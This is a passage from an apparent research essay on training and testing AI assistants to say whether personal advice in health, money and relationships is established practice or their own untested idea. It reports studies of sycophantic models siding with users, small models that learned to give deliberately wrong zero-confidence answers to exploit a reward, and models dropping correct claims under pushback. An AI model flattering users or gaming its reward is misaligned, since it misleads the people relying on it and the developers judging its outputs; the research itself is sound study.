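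Most of the increase in hedges came from longer text, so it is weak evidence that the drafts were overconfident. Reworded passages grew from 3.8 to 5.45 words on average, while the rate rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 hedges per 100 words. The team's list of hedges also included words such as "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with doubt. About 90% of sections had no hedging-related edit in their reworded text. The preference for "possibly" over "likely" still suggests that some drafts overstated certainty, and a person at home has no clinician to correct that.

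### Checking and following health advice

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online about where they looked for health information. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot, 12 (19%) had checked its information elsewhere and 30 (48%) had followed its advice, so at least 18 had followed its advice without checking.

People followed advice from chatbots less often than advice from search engines, health websites, forums and social media, which Yun and Bickmore interpret as caution. They also checked chatbot advice less often, which could suggest over-trust. With only 63 chatbot users in the sample, the true share who check could be anywhere from about 11% to 30% on sampling error alone, and people who take online surveys for pay may not resemble other users.

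In a larger survey by KFF, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Not following up is sometimes sensible. The nurse doesn't need a doctor's permission to get up at the same time every day, but she might want a doctor to look at a plan that could leave her drowsy while driving. The poll didn't distinguish between advice that needed a professional's review and advice that didn't.

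Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (2026), surveyed more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% said that its advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider. Raynes and Maese estimate that this represents 14 million people, which is hard to reconcile with their report that 25% of adults, or roughly 67 million people, have used AI for health, since 14% of 67 million is about 9 million. Either number would be large, though some of the skipped visits were probably unnecessary.

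The surveys disagree about trust, largely because their questions differed. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for reliable health information. Raynes and Maese offered a neutral option, and only 33% of recent users said they trusted the information, 4% of them strongly. People can evidently act on advice they only half believe, so a label that lowers trust won't necessarily change what they do.

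Many users may also feel they don't need a label. In a second KFF poll, in June 2026, most people who used AI or social media for health information were confident they could tell true information from false.

### Advice on investing, tax and pensions

Some financial advice depends on rules that anyone can look up. In November 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? reported on a test of six AI tools with 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. One question asked how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The allowance was actually £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot didn't notice the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to exceed the limit. Labelling the advice as established or new would not have helped much. Spreading the money across a few broad funds might be standard guidance, and the assistant could truthfully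 have said so while applying it to a sum the rules didn't allow.

Investment advice is harder to grade, because no single portfolio is correct for a given investor. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Christian Fieberg and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 imaginary investors who differed in traits such as home country and risk tolerance. The models generally adapted their advice to the investor, and the portfolios had historically performed about as well as professionally managed benchmarks.

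That comparison is a back-test. A model that recommends shares today may have learned from its training data which companies did well over the period used to judge it.

*Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) reached a less favourable conclusion. The models' portfolios carried more risk on all five measures in the study. They were too concentrated in particular countries and industries, followed recent trends, relied on active investments and cost more in fees. Changing the prompt only partly reduced these problems.

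The two results are compatible because a portfolio can hold the right proportion of shares for a cautious investor and still have too many of those shares in American technology companies. But both studies scored the portfolios and not the models' explanations, so they can't show whether the models separated standard guidance, such as holding a diversified fund, from their own choice of industries.

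That separation would be fairly easy to make in finance, where standard guidance is often written down. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority tells British advisers to start by assuming that leaving a defined-benefit pension, which pays a guaranteed income for life, will be unsuitable. An assistant that devises a plan to transfer such a pension into shares could state that the plan goes against this assumption. An auditor could check for that statement much more easily than they could decide whether the plan is good.

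In a 2025 survey for Lloyds Banking Group, more than half of British adults said they had used AI in the past year to help manage their money, though this covers anything from a household budget to a pension. The survey doesn't show how many acted on a recommendation. In a 2024 experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission, Canadians investing hypothetical money followed a suggestion about equally closely whether it came from a human adviser or an AI tool, and most closely when it came from a human who used AI. They might be more careful with their own savings.

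Regulators have mostly responded with warnings. In March 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority warned investors that financial regulators neither authorise nor supervise public AI tools, and that these tools may have no duty to act in the user's interest.

Users are also unlikely to find out from experience that an investment strategy is bad. Suppose the assistant's buying rule for a freelancer earns 2 percentage points a year less than an index fund on average, and the yearly gap between the two varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. After *n* years, the average gap has a standard error of 10/√*n*. It would take 100 years for the 2-point loss to reach twice the standard error, roughly the usual threshold for ruling out chance. The nurse will have some idea within weeks of whether she sleeps better, but the freelancer may never know that her rule does worse than an index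 fund, so she depends much more on being told at the start that the rule is the assistant's own.

### Chatbots in personal disputes

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities, classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. People were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so that share would amount to about 340 million messages a week.

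People who ask about a quarrel usually describe it from their own side, and chatbots tend to agree with them. Myra Cheng and colleagues released *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in October 2025 and published it in *Science* in March 2026. They compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the advisers did. The team also used posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge personal disputes. When readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

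The forum's verdict is an imperfect standard because its readers also hear only one side and may enjoy condemning people. But the team's experiments, with 2,405 participants, suggest that the model's agreement is harmful regardless of who is right. After a single conversation with a flattering model, people were more certain they had been right and less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. Training assistants on users' ratings therefore rewards flattery, and users' satisfaction is poor evidence that the advice was sound.

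*ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier test by several of the same researchers, gave models each side of a dispute in a separate conversation. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong. If the two brothers who have fallen out both asked the same assistant, each could get written support for his own version.

Flattery also departs from accepted counselling practice. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues worked with trained peer counsellors and licensed psychologists to assess models instructed to act as therapists. They identified 15 kinds of ethical risk, including reinforcing a person's harmful beliefs and giving generic advice that ignored their circumstances. This kind of study can show which problems occur, but not how often they arise when people casually ask for advice about a partner.

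Users may find it hard to notice when advice departs from established practice. In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), Dorian Hatch and colleagues showed 830 people replies from ChatGPT and from therapists to descriptions of couples in therapy. People could barely tell the replies apart and rated ChatGPT's higher on qualities such as empathy. A reply may sound like a good therapist's and still recommend something no therapist would.

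Relationship advice is harder to label as established or untested than medical or financial advice. Researchers have tested little of it, and counsellors' common recommendations are often unwritten and vary from one counsellor to the next.

Advice can be established for one use and not for another, and an assistant that hears only one side of a dispute may misjudge which use applies. Suppose a woman writes that she and her husband argue constantly and asks for a way to talk things through. The assistant could reasonably suggest a structured listening exercise from couple therapy and accurately call it an accepted method for couples who argue. But if she has left out that he has threatened her, that label would be wrong for her, and the exercise could put her at risk. Therapists normally screen for violence before they begin joint sessions.

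So a label for relationship advice has to say how much the assistant knows about the situation, as well as whether the method is established. For the two brothers, the assistant might write, "I've only heard your side, and a counsellor would want to know how he sees it. Writing him a letter is a common suggestion. The three weeks of silence are my own idea, and he could take them as a punishment." The user can then ask his brother for his side, send the letter and drop the silence.

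No one has tested whether telling users that a plan is new would counteract flattery, and it might not. A model can be honest that its plan for handling a quarrel is new and still mislead the user by telling him he is entirely in the right.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

In the best-known case of harm from an AI's health information, a 60-year-old man ate sodium bromide instead of table salt (sodium chloride) for three months, then arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he began to hallucinate, tried to leave and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3.

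The man had read about the dangers of salt and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He told the doctors he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors never saw the conversation. They infer from the timing that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and suspect that the answer was about other uses of the chemicals, such as cleaning. Nobody knows whether he mentioned that he planned to eat the bromide, or whether he ignored a warning.

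When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible without confirming it. Newer models seem to handle the question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (2026), Illingworth put it to four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the mistake, though he found their answers incomplete.

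One case can't show how common such harm is. This one became public only because doctors identified the cause, the patient mentioned ChatGPT and the doctors wrote a report. If doctors recognise half of such poisonings, half of those patients mention the chatbot, and doctors publish 1% of the cases they learn about, one published case would represent about 400 poisonings. If they publish 20%, it would represent 20. Surveys don't show how common the harm is either. In Raynes and Maese's survey, 11% of recent users said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe, but users who don't recognise unsafe advice can't report it, and they are more likely to follow it than those who do.

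The case also can't show whether a status label would have protected him. The doctors write that he had decided to run a personal experiment, so he apparently knew he was trying something unusual. Being told that nobody had tested the idea might only have encouraged him.

An assistant that presented bromide as a new idea would have been wrong, and would have hidden the most important fact about it, that people had already tried it and it had made many of them ill. Companies once sold bromide salts as remedies for insomnia and anxiety, and in the early twentieth century bromide poisoning may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. American regulators removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989.

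## Training models to label advice and checking the labels

An assistant sounds equally sure of all its advice partly because of how developers train it. Researchers have tested several training methods that could change this, but nearly all their experiments are about a model's confidence in its answers to factual or mathematical questions. None of the experiments described here involved training a model to say whether its advice is established practice or an untested idea, though parts of them would apply to that task.

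### Why ordinary training favours assured answers

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it using feedback on its answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces overconfidence to this stage, because the people comparing answers were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A reward model that learns this bias will tend to score the nurse's timetable lower if the answer says it is untested.

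Scoring answers only as right or wrong also favours confident answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students in an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

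They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends this criticism to reward models.

This argument applies only partly to status labels. A model that says "I don't know" gives up the points a guess might have earned, but a model that labels its advice still gives an answer. A grader who checks only whether the advice is right would give the same score with or without the label, so right-or-wrong scoring neither encourages nor discourages labels. Raters' dislike of uncertainty does discourage them, so it is probably the bigger obstacle.

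### Stated penalties for mistakes

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

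*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested these penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

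The researchers also tried having the model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. This improved the scores of all four models whenever the question stated the penalty. When it didn't, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it.

A developer could state the penalty for a wrong status label in the same way. But applying the penalty requires knowing the right label, and for the nurse's timetable, someone would have to search the literature to find it.

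### Rewards for honest confidence

The *Brier score*, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, measures how far a stated confidence was from the outcome. If a speaker states confidence *q*, and *a* is 1 when the statement turns out right and 0 when it's wrong, the penalty is (*q* − *a*)². When the true chance of being right is *p*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The speaker can't change the first part, and the second is zero only if the stated confidence equals the true chance. For a plan with a 70% chance of working, the average penalty is 0.21 for saying "70%" and about 0.27 for saying "95%". Statisticians call a score a *proper scoring rule* if stating one's honest confidence gives the best average score.

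Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added this penalty to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. Their reward was *a* − (*q* − *a*)², where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. A fully confident right answer earns 1 point and a fully confident wrong answer loses 1. If the model states its true chance *p* of being right, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, a model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

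Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that each depended on two paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs, removed one or removed both, so the model sometimes lacked the evidence it needed. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error on similar questions | Calibration error on six other question sets |
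|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the gap still averaged 21 percentage points, and personal advice is much further from the training questions than any of the six other sets.

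*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is negative when *p* is below one half. The model can then do better on hard questions by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

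Small models did learn to do this. With the doubled penalty, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on the hardest version of the paragraph questions was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% when only right answers counted. Its accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell almost to zero on another. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

Other researchers have since varied the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also rewards accurate confidence in the model's reasoning, before it gives a final answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) takes the confidence from a separate readout that developers can train directly, because training a model through the numbers it writes has drawbacks. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), when the correct label is already known, developers can train directly on the scoring rule instead of using trial and error, and reach the same optimum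 with less noise.

None of this would help the nurse directly, because a perfectly calibrated model could still give CBT-I and its own timetable the same 70% chance of helping. But a scoring rule works for any statement that someone can check, so the model could instead give the probability that somebody has tested the timetable. The developer could then score that probability against the results of a specialist's search.

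### Training on what readers conclude

A correct label is of little use if readers misunderstand it. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore rewarded a model, Llama 2 7B, based on what readers concluded from its text. The model wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. Having people read every paragraph would have been too slow, so another model acted as the reader during training.

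The researchers had first taught the model to express confidence. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic, had a stronger model summarise them and state how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama on the summaries. The finished model wrote sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence that he has worked as a chief designer". Human readers made better-calibrated forecasts with its text than with text from a model trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate.

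This is probably the most useful of the methods for status labels. After reading the nurse's answer, readers could estimate the chance that anyone has tested the whole timetable. The reward is about −0.11 if they give the truth a probability of 90%, −0.69 at 50%, and −2.30 at 10%. A clear sentence such as "I put this timetable together myself" would receive a higher reward than "research in this area is evolving", whatever a panel of experts thought of the wording.

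But Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text. A tired nurse may skim the answer, so a developer would need to check the stand-in reader against people who read the way users do.

### Hedges that match a model's consistency

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, chose a model's hedges based on how consistent its answers were. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, samples ten answers to each question and measures confidence in each answer as the share of the others that don't contradict it. It then converts this number into a phrase, using a table based on research into how people interpret such phrases. For example, 0.40 to 0.55 becomes "possible", 0.70 to 0.80 becomes "quite likely" and anything above 0.90 becomes "certain". A second model works the phrase into the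 answer, and the original model trains on the results.

To measure success, the researchers adapted a score from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). The score compares how decisive each answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when a prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. Its accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

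Using this method unchanged would make status labels worse, because it measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, which may have little to do with the evidence. If the assistant suggests in every answer that the nurse move her sleep by forty minutes a day, the method would label the suggestion "certain", though nobody has tested it. If the assistant gives slightly different starting times for CBT-I in each answer, the method might label established advice merely "possible".

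The procedure is still useful. A developer could collect a model's own suggestions, have specialists determine whether each is established practice or untested, rewrite the suggestions with matching labels, and train the model on the result.

### A design for training on status

Developers could combine these methods to train models to label advice as established or untested, although nobody seems to have tested the combination. The training examples would have to separate the advice's status from the features that usually accompany it, such as an official tone or a familiar topic.

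| Advice in the training example | Correct label | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rising time, for a day worker with insomnia | Established practice | Labelling everything untested |
| A fixed rising time, for a nurse on rotating nights | Extrapolation | Applying a guideline's grade to someone it doesn't cover |
| Sleeping pills alongside CBT-I, as of 2025 | Customary practice | Treating acceptance as proof of testing |
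| Thigh-length stockings to prevent clots after a stroke | Tested and found ineffective | Relying on outdated guidelines, or offering a failed method as a new idea |
| The twelve-day timetable, in the style of a guideline | Novel synthesis | Judging status by tone |
| The twelve-day timetable, in casual language | Novel synthesis | Judging status by tone |

Graded guidelines could supply thousands of examples like the one about the day worker. Herrera-Perez and colleagues' catalogue of medical reversals could supply practices that later failed, preferably the 209 that systematic reviews confirmed. The deliberately altered pairs are especially important because, in Tayebi Arasteh's study, a simple word counter identified evidence grades better than the probes did. If new plans in the training data always sounded amateurish, a model would probably learn to detect amateurish writing instead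 of novelty.

New plans would be the most expensive examples to label, because specialists would have to search for earlier tests of each one. Developers could also include back-tested investment strategies, which advisers must already present as hypothetical, and relationship suggestions that experienced counsellors had labelled as common or unfamiliar.

The advice and its label need separate rewards. Suppose the nurse's answer scores 0.6 for usefulness with standard advice alone and 0.7 with a timetable added. If the model assigns a 50% probability to the timetable being new, reporting that probability in the label brings a Brier penalty of 0.25. A single combined reward would be 0.6 without the timetable and 0.45 with it, so the model would learn to leave out useful advice whose status is hard to judge. The developer can avoid this by finalizing the advice before the model writes the label,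 then applying the label's reward only to the words of the label.

Training also has to penalise a model that labels everything uncertain, and rewarding calibration alone won't do this. If one suggestion in five is new, a model that gives every suggestion a 20% chance of being new is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help users tell which suggestions are new. Band and colleagues make the same point about a model that always states its average accuracy.

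The Brier score does penalise the uninformative model, which has an average penalty of 0.16. A model that flags 90% of the new suggestions and 10% of the others, and gives accurate probabilities for the flagged and unflagged groups, has an average penalty of about 0.07.

### When to call advice new

It will often be unclear whether advice is new, so the assistant needs a rule for choosing the label. Suppose that calling established advice new does one unit of harm, and calling new advice established does five. If the chance that the advice is new is *p*, the expected harm is 5*p* from calling it established and 1 − *p* from calling it new. Calling it new therefore does less expected harm when *p* is above 1/6, or about 17%.

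If the first mistake is *k* times as bad as the second, the threshold is 1/(1 + *k*). Kalai and colleagues' 2026 formula gives an equivalent threshold for how sure a model must be before it answers. With a penalty of 5 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 5/6 sure, so here it should call advice established only if it is more than 5/6 sure that it is.

If there is a 10% chance that the timetable is new, the assistant should still call it established, because the expected loss is 0.5 for "established" and 0.9 for "new". If a search finds nothing and the chance rises to 36%, the expected losses become 1.8 and 0.64, and the assistant should call it new.

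The factor of five is only an example. For a plan that could make someone drowsy while driving, a developer might choose 50, which lowers the threshold to about 2%. For a harmless breathing exercise, the two mistakes might be equally bad, so the threshold would be 50%. It therefore makes sense to train the model to give a calibrated probability and apply the threshold afterwards, so the developer can change the factor without retraining the model.

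Tan and colleagues offer an alternative for models that can't learn accurate probabilities. They designed rewards that penalise slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models' errors were mostly in the intended direction. A developer could use such a reward to make a model less likely to call its advice established.

The cost rule can still lead an assistant to label too many suggestions as new. If 20 of 100 suggestions are new and the assistant can't tell which, each has a 20% chance of being new, which is above the 17% threshold. The assistant should then label all 100 as new, because the total penalty would be 80, compared with 100 for labelling them all as established. A model that correctly labels 18 of the 20 new suggestions and mislabels 8 of the established ones would reduce the penalty to 18.

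Even the 80 is probably too low, since the calculation assumes that users keep reading labels that appear on everything.

### Testing the labels

The most obvious check is to compare a model's labels with those of an expert panel. Overall agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. If 80 of 100 suggestions are established and 20 are new, a model that labels everything established matches the panel 80% of the time. *Macro-F1* is a fairer measure. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct with the share of the true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores. The model in this example scores 0.89 for "established", 0 for "new" and 0.44 overall. Experts also disagree, so researchers should report how closely two panels match before they judge the model.

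Asking a model the same question twice, first with only older sources and then with newer ones, shows whether it keeps up with the evidence. For example, its answer about combining sleeping pills with CBT-I should change once it can search sources from April 2026, when the American Academy of Sleep Medicine first made recommendations on the combination. A model that gives the later answer both times is probably answering from memory, and one that gives the earlier answer both times has missed the change. Gumus's benchmark could supply more questions for this test, because 11 of its 65 questions had an earlier review with a different conclusion.

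Researchers can also keep the claim the same and change the evidence, much as Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs from their questions. They could give a model a report of a trial with night-shift workers, then the same report with day workers, and ask about the nurse's four-hour block both times. The label should change when the workers do, but not when only the report's tone changes. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) inserted 50 phrases such as "I'm sure it's" and "Wikipedia says it's" into questions and found that accuracy could differ by more than 80% between them. The models they tested are old by now, but the test is easy to repeat.

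A model should also keep a correct label when a user disagrees with it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models responded when simulated users challenged their answers, for example with "That's baseless" or "That contradicts standard interpretations." Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim 65% of the time, softened it 18% of the time and dropped it 15% of the time. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of cases, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Of the replies that apologised, 59% still kept the claim, so an apology was a poor guide to whether the model had changed its position.

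In health advice, 57% of the replies deferred to someone else, often by recommending a doctor. Deferring may be sensible, but it doesn't show whether the model still classifies its advice as established.

The study measured whether models changed their claims, but not whether the changes were justified. A test of status labels would need challenges in both directions. The user might call the fixed rising time baseless, or insist that the timetable is proven because a colleague slept well on it. Neither remark should change a label, but the assistant should update the timetable's label if the user links to a real trial of it.

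Another risk in long conversations is that the assistant can start treating its own guess as fact. Early on, it might suggest that a four-hour block may steady the nurse's body clock. Twenty messages later it might write, "Since your body clock is now anchored, you can shorten your naps." The new advice depends on an untested idea, but the caveat is gone. If each message had a 95% chance of preserving the caveat, it would survive twenty messages about 36% of the time.

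Alnasser and colleagues' conversations had only four turns, so they couldn't show whether an assistant still treats a guess as a guess late in a long conversation. To test this, researchers could put a labelled guess at the start of a long conversation, have the simulated user later refer to it as a fact, and ask for advice that relies on it. The assistant passes if it mentions that the advice still depends on a guess.

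Finally, labels should help people make better decisions. Band and colleagues measured readers' forecasts, which is a step towards testing this, but not the decisions themselves. Researchers could give people several plans and ask which they would follow without checking, which they would abandon after a bad week and which they would take to a doctor. They could then score the choices by how serious each mistake would be. A label that leaves these choices unchanged would fail the test, even if experts consider it accurate.

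### Language models as judges

Most of these checks need thousands of judgements, so researchers usually have an LLM make them. The best-known evidence that this works in medicine comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded whether answers met the criteria, with a macro-F1 of about 0.71 against physicians' decisions. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1, slightly above the 0.681 between physicians.

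The judge was therefore about as good as another physician at this task, which was fairly easy to define. A physician had already written what a good answer should contain, and GPT-4.1 only had to decide whether it was there. It could probably check whether an answer includes the sentence "Nobody has tested this timetable," but that is different from deciding whether the sentence is true, and LLM judges have done poorly at recognising new ideas. The physicians also agreed with each other only modestly, so a verdict that matches theirs could still be wrong.

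Model judges seem to read standard hedges well. Eikema and colleagues rated how decisive 100 answers sounded and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between their ratings and GPT-5's. But those answers came from a model trained on a fixed list of nine phrases. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used more varied wording and asked people to rate the confidence it conveyed from 0 to 100. GPT-5's typical error was about 14 to 17 points, depending on the prompt, compared with 7 for a much smaller model that had the advantage of training on human ratings from the same survey. The smaller model was also far cheaper to run.

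Gradual changes are harder for judges to detect. Alnasser and colleagues' judge agreed with a human expert on 97% of apologies but on only 71% of decisions about whether a model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. Two human experts agreed on these decisions just 69% of the time, so the distinction is difficult for people too. A judge could easily miss the same kind of change in a label, such as from "nobody has tested this" to "this isn't widely tested".

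The choice of judge can also change the results. Gumus cites WellnessBench, a company's benchmark on health conversations with adolescents, where changing the judge moved the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. In his own benchmark, two judges agreed on 94% of decisions when the agents could find the review, but they disagreed over one penalty, for citing irrelevant sources, and this changed the ranking of the agents. With an early version of his rubric, the judge treated an empty answer as a refusal on 14 of 30 questions, a mistake he found only because he had deliberately submitted empty answers.

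A similar test would show whether a judge penalizes honest labels, as WildBench's rubric may penalize "I don't know". The developer could submit the nurse's answer twice, once with the sentence "I don't know of anyone who has tested this timetable" and once without it. If the labelled version scores lower, training on that judge's scores will teach the assistant to leave the label out.
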